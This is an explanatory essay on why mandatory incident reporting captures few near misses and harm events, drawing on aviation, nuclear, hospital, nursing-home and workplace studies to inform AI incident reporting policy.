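# Why mandatory incident reporting misses so much outside aviation, and what that means for AI

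## What incident reporting systems do and what a near miss is

An incident reporting system is a formal channel through which people or organisations report accidents, and events that could have become accidents, to a body responsible for safety. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) compares such systems across nine US industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. Some systems accept reports from anyone, while others impose a legal duty to report, usually only for serious events. For example, hospitals must report severe incidents to state agencies, and airlines must report certain accidents and collisions to the aviation regulator. Legislators have begun to place a similar duty on companies that build general-purpose AI, which can be used for many different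 tasks. According to the conference version of the same paper (Wei and Heim, 2026), China, the European Union, California and South Korea had adopted such a duty by November 2025.

Even when reporting is mandatory, an event gets reported only if someone sees it, recognises that the rule covers it, and speaks up, often about their own or their employer's mistake. In most industries a large share of events goes unreported because one of these steps fails, though aviation is the usual counterexample.

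### Hazard, near miss and harm

Suppose a forklift drips oil onto a warehouse walkway. The oil is a hazard, a condition that can cause harm. A worker steps in it and skids, but grabs a shelf and stays upright. That is a near miss, an event that could have caused harm but did not. An hour later a colleague steps in the same patch, falls and breaks a wrist, which is a harm event. The skid and the fall are both incidents, but the oil on its own is not, because nothing has happened yet.

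The trade magazine Occupational Health & Safety (2026) quotes the US workplace safety agency's definition, under which only "a slight shift in time or position" separates a near miss from damage or injury. Britain's Health and Safety Executive, in *Investigating accidents and incidents* (2004), says that pure luck often decides which of the two occurs, so employers should value investigating a near miss as highly as investigating an injury. That advice holds only if near misses and injuries have the same causes. Leape and Abookire (2005), in *WHO Draft Guidelines for Adverse Event Reporting and Learning Systems*, written for the World Health Organization (WHO), note that people in the field assume this but have not proved it.

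A practical advantage of near misses is that witnesses are more willing to talk about them than about injuries. The Health and Safety Executive gives the example of an operator who opens the wrong valve and releases boiling water. If the water hits nobody, the operator may well admit the mistake and add that the valves all look the same, which is information the employer can use. The operator is more likely to say they have no idea how it happened if the water hits a colleague.

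But near misses are harder to detect than hazards or accidents. An inspector can find the oil at any time until someone mops it up, and a broken wrist leaves a casualty, a medical record and a gap in the rota. The skid lasts a second and leaves no trace, so nobody else will know about it unless the worker mentions it or a camera recorded it. Wei and Heim make the same distinction for AI. Testers can find a dangerous capability in a model before anything goes wrong, but an incident comes to light only after the model has interacted with the outside world. Their example of an AI near miss is a political deepfake that a system generates for a user and social media platforms remove before it spreads.

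Definitions of these terms vary, so two authorities could watch the same warehouse and publish quite different incident totals without either making an error. In WHO's *Patient Safety Incident Reporting and Learning Systems* (2020), a near miss is an incident that did not reach the patient. For example, a nurse connects a unit of blood to the wrong patient's line, and someone catches the error before the transfusion starts. If the blood runs in and turns out to be compatible, WHO calls it a "no harm incident". Both cases would be near misses under Wei and Heim's definition. The Health and Safety Executive counts the oil patch itself as an "incident" and puts the broken wrist in a separate class, "accidents".

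### Learning and accountability

Incident reporting systems have two main purposes, learning and accountability, which conflict with each other. Learning means using past incidents to change products and procedures so that fewer people are harmed later. Accountability means making those responsible for past harm answer for it, through corrective orders or penalties, and deterring others from carelessness.

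In the warehouse example, a safety engineer who wants to learn from what happened needs a detailed account from the worker who skidded, and ideally from the mechanic who skipped the forklift's last service. The obvious way to get these accounts is to promise both people that they won't suffer for giving them. A regulator who wants accountability needs the employer's name, an account that will stand up in a dispute, and the freedom to issue a fine. These needs conflict because the promises restrict what the regulator can do, and fines discourage other workers from speaking up.

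This is why Wei and Heim find that systems with both goals are rare in practice, though possible in theory. If reporting were voluntary, few firms would confess directly to an agency that could fine them. In healthcare, some US states require hospitals to report certain serious events. Leape and Abookire write that most of these reports bring no response, the state agencies seldom share what they find, and sanctions remain possible. Hospitals therefore tend to see reporting as "all risk and no gain", and the agencies receive relatively few reports.

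Accountability can still be useful. Wei and Heim cite a study of US laws that require firms to report data breaches to state attorneys general. Consumer complaints of identity theft fell by 10.1% on average, possibly because the prospect of having to report pushed firms towards safer practices. A learning system that promised everyone confidentiality could not have had that effect. The public also has a claim to accountability. In surveys that Leape and Abookire cite, 62–73% of Americans thought that healthcare providers should have to publish what investigators learn about serious events.

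It is less clear how deeply the goals of accountability and learning conflict. Wei and Heim suggest building a separate system for each. Leape and Abookire think accountability systems can and should also support learning, provided that the agency investigates and shares the lessons. They point to Denmark, where the law requires healthcare providers to report adverse events so that others can pool the information and improve care. The Danish case suggests that people are deterred by the risk that a report will be used as evidence against them, rather than by the requirement to file it. A legislature can require reports and still limit what anyone may do to the people who file them.

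### The main design choices

The designers of a reporting system must first decide whether reporting is mandatory or voluntary. In a mandatory system, an authority requires reports of defined events and can impose civil or criminal penalties for failing to report them. The legal test for whether an event must be reported is called the reporting threshold. In a voluntary system, failing to report has no formal consequences, and the system's operator may offer benefits in return for reports, such as technical help or access to other people's data. Voluntary systems usually cover a wider range of events, but mandatory systems can still collect many reports. One analysis that Wei and Heim cite estimates that 90% of the reports in MedWatch, the US regulator's central database for problems with drugs and medical devices, come from manufacturers that are legally required to report.

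Designers of a reporting system must also decide who will know the reporter's name. In an open system, everyone who sees the report also sees who sent it. In a confidential system, a few trusted people know the name and keep it private. In an anonymous system, only the reporter knows. Anonymity protects reporters the most but also loses the most information, because investigators cannot contact the reporter with questions. Leape and Abookire write that learning systems have done best with confidential reports from people who did not feel at risk.

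Incident reports can go to a regulator or to a neutral recipient, meaning an agency with no power over the industry. A regulator can act on a report at once by inspecting, ordering repairs or prosecuting, which also gives people reason to fear reporting to it. A neutral recipient cannot punish reporters, so it can win their trust more easily. Wei and Heim add that a regulator may not want many reports, since they can make its own supervision look poor. The best-known neutral recipient is NASA, the US space agency, which runs the voluntary Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) for pilots and other aviation staff.

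In practice, certain choices tend to go together. A typical accountability system is mandatory, covers a short list of serious events and has organisations send named reports to a regulator. A typical learning system is voluntary and confidential, and covers a broad range of events. Some countries run both. In the Netherlands, Leape and Abookire report, hospitals had to tell the health inspectorate about events that led to death or permanent impairment, while reporting other adverse events was voluntary. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, proposes a similar mixture for AI in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, with a third channel for the public and journalists. It argues that each channel has gaps on its own.

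### From the event to the correction

The skid in the warehouse has to pass through five stages before it leads to a repaired forklift. Someone notices the event, judges it reportable and reports it; then the recipient analyses the report, and somebody acts on the analysis. These five stages are enough to show where events get lost, though safety researchers have also divided the process in other ways. *Near-miss incident management in the chemical process industry* (2003) presents a seven-stage framework, based on more than 100 interviews at 20 chemical and pharmaceutical sites, to help a site find the weak links in its own programme.

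The first three determine the capture rate, the share of all the events that occurred which end up in the system:

capture rate = P(noticed) × P(judged reportable, once noticed) × P(reported, once judged reportable)

In an invented example, 1,000 near misses occur. Staff notice 60% of them (600), judge half of those reportable (300), and report 40% of those (120). The capture rate is 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.12, so the authority learns of 12% of the near misses, though no single stage looks disastrous. A rate this low is plausible, since in studies that WHO cites, healthcare reporting systems detected 7–15% of adverse events.

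If the authority makes reporting painless and penalties for silence severe, so that staff report every event they judge reportable, the capture rate rises only from 12% to 30%. Staff can't report events they didn't notice, and they won't report those they think fall outside the rule. An auditor who checked only the 300 events that staff had noticed and judged reportable would find 40% of them on file and might wrongly conclude that the main problem was reluctance to report, because the audit would leave out the 700 events that staff either missed or judged not reportable.

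A legal duty to report mostly affects the last of the three factors. The wording of the threshold governs the middle one, and it can exclude events without anyone breaking the law. If the rule covers only injuries, the worker who skidded and told nobody complied with it. Noticing depends on whether people are watching and whether equipment such as a camera or a flight recorder is running, not on the duty or the threshold. Such equipment can also bring an event to an authority's attention without a human report, in which case the product above understates what the authority knows.

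The factors also differ between kinds of event. Leape and Abookire remark that harm to a patient is usually obvious, so the first factor is probably high for serious injuries. It is lower for near misses, which often fall below the threshold as well. A single capture rate for a whole industry can therefore hide a very low rate for near misses behind a decent one for deaths. Nobody can calculate either rate from the reports alone, because they provide only the numerator. The total number of events has to come from another source, such as a review of medical records.

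The value of a report depends on what people do with it. Leape and Abookire describe a hospital where someone mistakenly connects an oxygen tube to a patient's intravenous line, and air enters the bloodstream. The connectors looked alike and the lights were dim. The hospital might respond by labelling its tubes, a weak and cumbersome fix. If it also reports the event, and an outside body compares the case with similar ones from elsewhere, the remedy could be a rule that manufacturers make connectors that do not fit each other, which no hospital could bring about alone. But this happens only if somebody compares the reports and somebody else has the power to change the connectors.

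A reporting system can underperform by missing events, which is a matter of the capture rate, or by failing to prevent the next accident, which depends on the whole chain. It may do badly in one respect and well in the other. An agency that received every report but read none would have a perfect capture rate and no effect on safety. Leape and Abookire note that experts can sometimes recognise a new hazard from a small number of reports. They give the example of a US medication-safety institute that was among the first to warn of deaths from accidental injections of concentrated potassium chloride and to recommend removing it from patient care units. A low capture rate would not necessarily have prevented that warning, but it would make the same reports unreliable for estimating how often such injections happen or whether they are becoming rarer.

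## What near misses reveal about severe accidents

Severe accidents are rare, so an industry that learns only from them learns slowly, and only after serious harm. Near misses are far more common and hurt nobody. Catherine Tinsley, a management professor at Georgetown University, writes that near misses precede many, perhaps most, man-made disasters. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties has proposed collecting reports of AI near misses. But even if every disaster followed a near miss, most near misses could still lead to nothing worse, so an agency with thousands of reports would have to work out which few matter.

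### The accident triangle

The usual argument for collecting near misses goes back to H. W. Heinrich, who had worked mainly in insurance when he published *Industrial Accident Prevention* in 1931. Wright (2002), in *The analysis of UK railway accidents and incidents*, traces what became of his figures. Heinrich examined insurance claims for disabling injuries and estimated that, of 330 similar accidents to the same person, such as slipping on oil, 300 would cause no injury, 29 a minor injury and one a major injury. He had to estimate the 300 because accidents without injuries don't lead to injury claims.

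Frank Bird, who also worked for an insurer, later analysed 1,753,498 accident reports from 297 companies. For each serious or disabling injury, he found 10 minor injuries, 30 accidents with property damage and 600 incidents with no visible damage. Other data give quite different ratios. West German accident records suggested about 70,000 near accidents for every death. Wright points out that each kind of work has its own ratio, and that railway maintenance workers tend to have either a near miss or a fatal accident, with little in between.

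Safety managers have often expected that shrinking the base of the triangle will shrink the top in proportion, which is true only if the ratio between them is stable. Wright cites oil industry statistics in which the number of deaths had a correlation of 0.66 with the number of injuries that kept someone off work (1 would be a perfect linear relation and 0 would be none). The correlation was 0.47 between deaths and milder injuries, after which the worker returned the next day to other duties. The two classes of injury had a correlation of only 0.27 with each other, although they are adjacent in the triangle. Part of the problem may be that companies defined these injuries differently and some did not count the milder ones.

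Dan Petersen and Nestor Roos, Heinrich's co-authors on the 1980 edition, warned against the forecast. Over 40 years the US injury rate had fallen by 80%, but the rate of deaths and permanent total disabilities had fallen by only 67%. These severe outcomes therefore became about 65% more common relative to all injuries (0.33 / 0.20 = 1.65). Wright reads the same numbers as a sign that minor and severe accidents are related, since both fell a long way. The numbers can't settle whether they are related, because better machinery or a shift away from dangerous work could have reduced both.

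### Do near misses and accidents have the same causes?

Heinrich also claimed that near misses, minor injuries and major injuries have the same causes, an idea now known as the common-cause hypothesis. His evidence was thin. He assigned a single cause to each of 50,000 accidents, apparently working alone. Later editions of the book left the analysis out without explanation.

Researchers have often tested the triangle, which is about the ratio of near misses to accidents, and believed they were testing the hypothesis that both have the same causes. Wright uses a railway level crossing to show the difference. A car and a train may meet because the driver tried to beat the train or because the warning lights failed. How many people die depends on other things, such as the speed of the train and the number of passengers. The same broken light could therefore cause a near miss or a disaster, whatever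 the ratio between them.

The main objection is that the most common events may have little to do with the fatal ones. In figures from the 1980 edition, handling materials accounted for 25% of temporary total disabilities but only 6% of deaths and permanent total disabilities. Electricity accounted for a negligible share of the temporary disabilities but 13% of the deaths and permanent total disabilities. The safety researcher Andrew Hale found that almost all the lost-time injuries at a Dutch chemical plant happened during activities such as walking around the site or using the stairs. The plant could prevent all of those injuries without learning whether a reactor vessel was about to leak.

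Wright answers that "electricity" and "handling materials" are types of accident, and that a test of the hypothesis has to compare causes, such as poor training. This is a fair point about method, but it doesn't help a manager who has 500 reports of slips and wants to prevent an explosion. Hale's proposal to use a separate triangle for each type of event is more useful. Within each triangle, only near misses that could have become severe are likely to share causes with severe accidents. For example, a valve almost releasing toxic gas belongs in the same triangle as actual gas releases, not with stumbles on the stairs.

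Few studies have compared causes directly. Kaplan, Battles and Mercer (1998), whose work Wright reviews, looked at 371 reported errors in blood transfusion. They found no significant difference between the causes of near misses and actual events when the outcome was serious or could have been, but the causes did differ when the error could have done no harm. This fits Hale's proposal, though the researchers compared only broad categories of cause and used a very strict test for differences. In Finland, Salminen and colleagues (1992) compared 20 fatal accidents with 79 other serious ones and found that the mix of contributing factors differed. They had no separate group of near misses, so their result applies only to the top of the triangle.

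Wright tested the hypothesis on 240 incidents from one British railway company, drawn from management investigations and a voluntary confidential scheme. Wright sorted them into those that caused death or injury, those that caused damage, and near misses, and assigned them 750 causal factors of 21 types. Only three types differed significantly between the groups: training, procedures, and errors from lack of knowledge. Wright calls this "qualified support" for the hypothesis. The caution is justified, because each group had an average of about 12 factors of each type, too few to reveal any but large differences.

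*Predicting the causes of SPAD incidents* (Wright, Dabekaussen and van der Schaaf, 2007), a later Dutch study, compared cases in which a train passed a red signal and found that accidents and near misses had the same patterns of causes. The hypothesis should hold best in this kind of comparison, because the initial error is the same and the outcome depends largely on whether another train is in the way. The evidence reasonably supports using near misses to study accidents of the same type, but provides very little support for using a company's total of minor events to judge its risk of disaster.

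### What a clean record can prove

Near misses are also supposed to help with a statistical problem. Suppose a process has run n times without a severe accident, and each run independently carries the same accident probability p. The chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which a record this clean would occur only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

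The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 10,000 clean runs, the bound is 3 in 10,000, so the true failure rate could be one in 4,000 runs or one in ten million.

Now suppose that 30 of those runs were near misses, and that each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending in a severe accident. Then:

accident rate = (30 / 10,000) × (1 / 1,000) = 3 in a million

This is a best estimate, whereas 3 in 10,000 was a ceiling, but it is a hundred times lower without any further runs of the process. All of the improvement comes from the 1 in 1,000 chance. If the true chance is 1 in 10, the estimate returns to 3 in 10,000. Uncertainty in the count of near misses matters much less. With 30 on record, random variation would put the long-run average between about 20 and 43.

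The 1 in 1,000 figure has to come from knowledge of how the system works, in particular which safeguards were left and how often each fails, because there are too few near misses to establish it. All 30 ended without an accident, so by the same rule the chance that a near miss becomes an accident could be as high as 3/30, or 1 in 10. Multiplying that by the near-miss rate gives 3 in 10,000, the same bound that the clean record gave without counting near misses. To show from experience alone that a near miss has less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of becoming an accident, the operator would need about 3,000 near misses without an accident, which at this rate would take a million runs.

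Missing reports also make the risk estimate too low. At the 12% capture rate in the earlier example, three or four of the 30 near misses would be on file, and the process would look about eight times safer than it is. The estimate also leaves out any accident that begins in a way nobody has recorded as a near miss.

Asking reporters how badly things could have gone is a poor substitute for that knowledge. The railway scheme that Wright drew on asked this, and reporters said someone could have died in a third of the incidents. Wright suspects that some reporters exaggerated to get attention and others imagined every possible failure happening at once. The scheme's administrators then tried their own rating scale, but its results were unreliable.

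### How the nuclear regulator calculates the odds

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses models of each plant to work out how close an event came to causing a severe accident, meaning damage to the reactor core. It set up its Accident Sequence Precursor programme in the summer of 1979, shortly after the accident at Three Mile Island, according to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004). A precursor is an event that could have been the first part of a severe accident.

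The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* describes how staff screen all the event reports that plant operators must file by law. If an event such as a loss of outside power has set off a dangerous sequence, they calculate the conditional core damage probability, which is the chance that the core would have suffered damage given that event and any equipment failures that occurred. If equipment was broken for a while but was never needed, they calculate how much this raised the probability of core damage over that period. An event normally counts as a precursor if the calculated figure is at least 1 in a million, as "important" at 1 in 10,000 and as "significant" at 1 in 1,000.

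On 10 August 2020 a windstorm hit the Duane Arnold nuclear plant in Iowa and damaged all six of its outside power sources. The reactor shut down automatically, and two diesel generators powered the safety systems. About ten hours later, debris from the storm clogged a strainer in the water system that cooled one of the generators. Operators opened a bypass, the generator kept running, and outside power returned after about 25 hours. Nobody was hurt, the core was intact, and inspectors found no violation of more than minor significance.

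In *Duane Arnold Energy Center Loss of Offsite Power caused by High Winds*, Hunter (2021) calculated for the NRC what might have happened instead, using an event tree, a diagram that branches wherever a safety system could work or fail. Hunter treated everything that had gone wrong as certain: the loss of power, the clogged strainer and a fire pump that was out of service for maintenance. Systems that had worked kept their usual probability of failure, so the diesel generators could fail in the model even though they ran throughout the real event.

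Multiplying the probabilities along a branch gives the chance of that sequence, and adding up all the branches that end in core damage gives the total. In the most likely of these sequences, both diesel generators and both high-pressure pumps that could keep water over the core fail, and operators cannot restore power within 30 minutes. That sequence had a probability of 2.3 in 10,000 and made up about 35% of the total. The total was 8 in 10,000, or roughly 1 in 1,250, just below the threshold for a "significant" event. The NRC identified an event above that threshold in 2002, at the Davis-Besse plant.

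This method replaces one probability that can't be measured directly with many that engineers can examine separately. Tests and operating records show how often diesel generators fail to start. Other inputs rely more on judgement, such as the 1 in 1,000 chance that operators would fail to open the bypass in time. Hunter's range for the overall probability of core damage is 1 to 20 in 10,000, and even that depends on the model being right. The estimate assumes that portable backup pumps and generators could have helped, although nobody needed them on the day and data on their reliability were scarce. Hunter considered it appropriate to include them and assumed they would fail three times as often as permanent equipment. Without them, the probability would have been 78 in 10,000. Core damage is too rare for anyone to check such figures against outcomes, so they are more trustworthy for ranking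 events than as literal odds.

Ranking precursors by risk is useful in itself, because a simple tally would give them all equal weight. Hunter (2025), in *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report*, counts 74 precursors between 2015 and 2024. Two of them, both losses of outside power, carried about 65% of the total risk, and one of those was at Duane Arnold. In 2024, the programme's staff kept only 24 of 165 operator reports for analysis and found nine precursors among them. A tenth precursor came from an inspection finding about a failed diesel generator, for which the operator had issued no event report.

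Other plants could also act on what happened at Duane Arnold. The storm had threatened the outside power supply and the cooling of the backup generators at the same time, so the generators were less independent of the outside supply than they seemed. In *Information Notice 2021-03* (2021), the NRC told other operators which features would reduce the danger, including extra generators that do not need the same cooling water and a way to bypass clogged strainers.

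### Why near misses look like successes

The storm at Duane Arnold brought down the cooling towers, so nobody there could have thought the day was ordinary. Most near misses leave much less evidence, and the people involved may conclude that things went well.

Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, studied near misses in two sets of experiments. In the first, students and NASA staff and contractors rated a project manager whose decisions led to a success, a failure, or a near miss in which chance helped to avert failure. Participants rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success, and both ratings differed significantly from those after a failure. Luck had made the difference between the near miss and the failure, so participants were in effect giving the manager credit for it.

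The second set of experiments looked at the decisions people make next. Participants planned the daily operations of a vehicle and could consult estimates of damage to its wheels. In one experiment, everyone received data on past failures, but only one group also read a paragraph about near misses, according to Dillon and Tinsley's online supplement. The near-miss information led people to choose the riskier option because the danger felt smaller to them.

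Feeling safer after a near miss could be partly rational. Suppose someone thinks a hazard is equally likely to have a 10% or a 50% chance of causing disaster, an average of 30%. After one near miss, Bayes' rule gives more weight to the 10% figure and lowers the average to about 24%. Dillon and Tinsley considered this kind of updating but concluded that it did not explain their results. Participants felt safer without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability of failure. The bias is therefore hard to correct with better statistics, because a person can know the right probability and still take the risk.

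The effect extends beyond students in a laboratory. *Study Finds Disaster Near-Misses Can Produce Sense of Security* (Occupational Health & Safety, 2011) describes studies by Dillon, Tinsley and Matthew Cronin on flood insurance and hurricane evacuation. Both professional risk experts and members of the public became less inclined to protect themselves after a near miss.

A near miss can also alarm people, depending on how they understand it. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) aimed to explain when near misses lead to complacency and when they lead to action. An article on PreventionWeb describes their distinction between "resilient" near misses, which people take as proof that the system can cope, and "vulnerable" ones, which they take as proof that it nearly failed. The worker who grabbed the shelf might go home thinking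 about their quick reflexes or about how badly they could have been hurt. They are likely to mention the oil and the skid to a supervisor only if they are thinking about the injury they avoided.

When an organisation has the same near miss repeatedly, its people can stop treating it as a warning. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance in her study of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke up after launch in 1986. Hot gas had damaged seals in the booster rockets on several earlier flights, and because those flights came home safely, engineers and managers gradually accepted damage that the design did not allow for. Before the accident, the shuttle fleet had made 24 flights without losing a crew. By the rule of three, that record was compatible with a risk as high as about 1 in 8 per flight.

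This bias lowers the capture rate by reducing the share of noticed events that people judge reportable. It works even without fear of punishment, so a promise of confidentiality will do little for a worker who thinks that nothing happened. It can also affect the people who receive reports. Data on close encounters between aircraft had accumulated before the 2025 mid-air collision over the Potomac River in Washington. Managers seem to have some influence over the bias. BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* describes an analysis of in-flight anomalies on uncrewed NASA missions from 1989 to 2010. NASA recognised more of them as near misses when its leaders stressed the importance of the project and put safety ahead of goals such as efficiency.

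## How much goes unreported where reporting is required

Researchers have estimated underreporting in hospitals, nursing homes, workplaces and ships, where the law requires reports, by comparing the reports with a second source of information about the same events. The authorities had usually learned of between a tenth and three-quarters of the events in the second source, even though these were serious enough to injure someone or damage a ship. Voluntary schemes, such as the US one for collisions between aircraft and wildlife, need a separate comparison because not reporting breaks no rule.

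### How to count missing reports

One way to measure underreporting is to have experts review records kept for another purpose. Doctors and nurses read a sample of patients' charts, list every harm they find, and check which ones the hospital reported. This can reveal events that the staff never thought of as incidents. But it is slow, so the samples are small, and it misses anything nobody wrote down.

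Surveys can count incidents that left no paperwork. Interviewers ask a sample of households whether anyone was hurt at work in the past year. Statisticians then use the answers to estimate a national total and compare it with the number of reports. The answers depend on memory and on what people consider an injury. A survey also gives only a total, so it can't show which injuries went unreported.

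Researchers can also match two registers of the same kind of event, using a method that biologists use to estimate animal populations, capture–recapture. Suppose a regulator's register holds 200 accidents, an insurer's holds 150, and 100 accidents appear in both. The regulator therefore has two-thirds of the insurer's cases. If those cases are a fair sample of all accidents, the regulator has two-thirds of all accidents, and its 200 must be two-thirds of 300. In general, with n₁ and n₂ events in the two registers and m in both, the estimated total is:

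N = n₁ × n₂ / m = 200 × 150 / 100 = 300

The two registers hold 250 different accidents, and the formula implies that another 50 are in neither. The regulator's capture rate is therefore 200 out of an estimated 300, or 67%.

The formula assumes that being in one register doesn't make an accident more likely to be in the other, which is often false. A ship that burns in harbour makes the news, so the regulator and the insurer both hear about it, while an engine failure far out at sea may reach neither. This kind of overlap makes the estimated total too low and the regulator's share of it too high. Suppose there were 400 accidents, of which the regulator recorded 200 and the insurer 150. If the registers were independent, they would share about 75 accidents (200 × 150 / 400). If press coverage raises the overlap to 100, the formula gives a total of 300, and the regulator appears to have recorded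 67% of accidents when it recorded 50%.

Other errors raise the estimate by lowering m. A misspelt name or a wrong date can hide a match, and there are fewer matches if people who have told their insurer feel they needn't tell the regulator. A safer but weaker calculation uses only the 250 accidents that appear in at least one register. The regulator has 200 of them, so its capture rate can't be above 80%, however the registers are related.

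### Patient harm in US hospitals

The Office of Inspector General at the US health department (HHS OIG), which audits the department's programmes, tested whether hospitals report the harm they are supposed to report. Its *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* (2025) covers a nationally representative sample of 770 patients on Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people over 65, who left hospital in October 2018. Reviewers found 299 harm events in the patients' medical records. HHS OIG then asked the hospitals whether they had captured each event in their incident reporting or other surveillance systems and, if so, whether they had reported it to anyone outside the hospital. It received answers about 266 events.

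Hospitals had captured 94 of the 266 events, or 35%. This is consistent with the more widely quoted finding that they missed about half, because 49% of the events were absent from the hospitals' systems and OIG could not establish whether hospitals had captured the remaining 16%, according to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*.

Clinicians then checked the 94 captured events against two sets of rules. Federal rules require hospitals to report certain infections to a national tracking system, and Medicare can reduce its payments to hospitals that do not. In October 2018, 26 states and the District of Columbia also had mandatory reporting systems, most of them limited to a short list of very serious events. The rules required hospitals to report 15 of the 94 events, and hospitals reported 5. They reported four of the nine events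 required by the federal system and one of the eight required by the states. Two events fell under both sets of rules.

The one event reported to a state was heavy bleeding, caused by medication for blood clots, that left the patient with permanent brain injury. The other seven included two that caused permanent harm and two that contributed to a patient's death. One of those patients had dying intestinal tissue and waited five days for surgery. Staff at that hospital could not confirm whether anyone had reported the case.

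These counts are very small. On a simple binomial calculation, 5 out of 15 is compatible with a true reporting rate from 12% to 62%, and 1 out of 8 with any rate up to 53%. Hospitals also answered the survey in 2023, about five years after the events, and HHS OIG treated "don't know" as not reported, so some of the missing reports may exist. The study therefore supports the claim that hospitals fail to report serious events more strongly than it supports any particular rate of failure.

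In an earlier study by the same office, published in 2012, reviewers identified 293 harm events. State rules required hospitals to report 35 of them, and hospitals reported 3, or about 9%. This rate can't be compared directly with the later study's one in eight, because the 35 included events that hospitals had never noticed, while the eight were all events that hospitals had captured. If the uncaptured events in the later study were as likely to be reportable as the captured ones, states learned of about 4% of reportable events in 2018 (0.35 × 1/8). That assumption is plausible, since hospitals were no better at capturing severe events than temporary harm. With one report in the later study and three in the earlier one, there are too few reports to make the difference between 4% and 9% meaningful.

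Hospitals seem to have become better at capturing harm internally. In 2012, HHS OIG's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* put the share captured at 14%, compared with 35% in the newer figure. But the newer figure also counts harm captured by other surveillance systems, and Fierce Healthcare reports that hospitals most often found the 94 events through reviews of medical records (54%) or real-time patient monitoring (40%). Much of the gain may therefore have come from independent detection rather than from staff reporting more.

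The hospitals' explanations suggest that most events go unreported because nobody considers filing a report. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospitals miss 49% of patient harm events*, staff did not regard 46% of the missed events as harm, because they saw them as known complications or side effects. Another 20% were hard to distinguish from the patient's underlying disease, and 4% involved harm after discharge. About one in six were events that the hospital did not normally record, and several hospitals wanted only serious injuries or deaths recorded. Staff agreed that they should have captured only 8% of the missed events. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* attributes many of the missed events to narrow definitions of harm, and adds that hospitals investigated few of the events they did capture.

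Definitions also caused problems when hospitals reported to the federal system. One hospital did not report a gut infection with *Clostridioides difficile* because its staff thought the patient had arrived with it. The reviewing doctors found that the infection had developed more than three days after admission, so the hospital should have reported it. In other cases staff wrongly believed that an infection did not meet the criteria, or could not work out whether anyone had reported it. None of these explanations involves deliberate concealment, but a hospital that had hidden an event would be unlikely to tell a federal auditor.

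### Falls in nursing homes

A much larger study by the same office, *Nursing Homes Failed To Report 43 Percent of Falls With Major Injury* (HHS OIG, 2025), avoids the problem of small numbers. US nursing homes must file regular assessments of their residents, which include falls that cause major injury. The federal agency that runs Medicare uses those assessments to calculate the fall rates on its public comparison website. The study points out that a home that reports its falls may therefore get a worse score.

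Auditors used Medicare bills to find falls that nursing homes had not reported. When a resident falls and needs hospital treatment, the hospital's bill to Medicare records the injury. The auditors found about 42,000 such falls between July 2022 and June 2023. Nursing homes had left nearly 18,400 of them out of their assessments, according to the *Senior Care Policy Briefing* (2025) from LTCCC, an advocacy group for residents. The unreported share ranged from 21% in South Dakota to 64% in Washington, DC, and was highest among large, for-profit and chain-owned homes. An earlier check, which HHS OIG (2026) cites as a reason for the nursing-home study, found that home health agencies had failed to report 55% of comparable falls accurately.

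With 42,000 falls, chance can't explain the result. Difficulty recognising harm explained many of the hospitals' omissions, but it can't explain these, because the residents were hurt badly enough to go to hospital. Given the state figures, a family comparing homes in different states could also mistake poor reporting for good care.

### Workplace injuries in the United States and Britain

US employers must report every work-related death, hospital admission, amputation and loss of an eye to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) within a fixed time. The requirement to report single hospital admissions and amputations comes from a rule OSHA adopted in 2014. Department of Labor OIG (2018) counted 4,185 deaths and 23,282 severe injuries that employers reported between January 2015 and April 2017. A former head of OSHA thought that perhaps half or more of severe injuries had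 gone unreported.

Michigan offers a way to test that estimate, because its hospitals separately report work-related amputations to a state surveillance system. Reilly, Wang and Rosenman, in *Evaluation of the characteristics of injured workers and employer compliance*, matched the two sets of records for 2016 to 2018 by the worker's name, the employer, the date and the type of amputation. Employers had reported 575 amputations and hospitals 1,153, with 362 in both sets. The formula gives:

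N = 575 × 1,153 / 362 ≈ 1,831

There were 1,366 known amputations, so about 465 more were in neither set of records (the 95% confidence interval is 370 to 561).

Reilly and colleagues report an employer compliance rate of 42%, or 575 of the 1,366 known cases. The rate is 31% if the estimated total of 1,831 cases is used instead. Both figures are correct, but 42% is the rate for all amputations only if every one appeared in at least one set of records. Any improvement in the annual rate by 2018 was also small enough to be due to chance, even though employers had had about three years to learn the rule.

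Amputations are a good test of the legal duty to report because they are hard to miss and the rule covers partial as well as complete ones. Most missing reports must therefore involve injuries the employer knew about but didn't report, either because it didn't know the rule or because it didn't follow it. Employers with 250 or more staff reported 68% of their known cases, and those with ten or fewer reported 18%. But large nursing home operators were among the worst reporters in their sector, so size alone doesn't predict who will comply.

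Uneven reporting also misleads regulators about where the danger is. In Michigan in 2017, the agriculture, forestry, fishing and hunting sector had the highest amputation rate, at 55 per 100,000 workers, nearly twice the rate in manufacturing. But employers in that sector reported only 7 of the 48 known amputations (15%), while manufacturers reported 60% of theirs.

When an employer doesn't report an injury, the hazard that caused it can remain in place for months. At one home improvement store, an exposed chain and sprocket on a conveyor amputated two of a worker's fingers, and the employer did not report it. Inspectors learned of the injury from the hospital's report and arrived 170 days later, when the chain and sprocket were still exposed. Among the workplaces that Michigan inspected, the hazard remained in 70% of those where only the hospital had reported the amputation and 50% of those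 where the employer had reported it, even though the non-reporting employers had more time to fix the machine because inspectors typically reached them 100 days later than the others.

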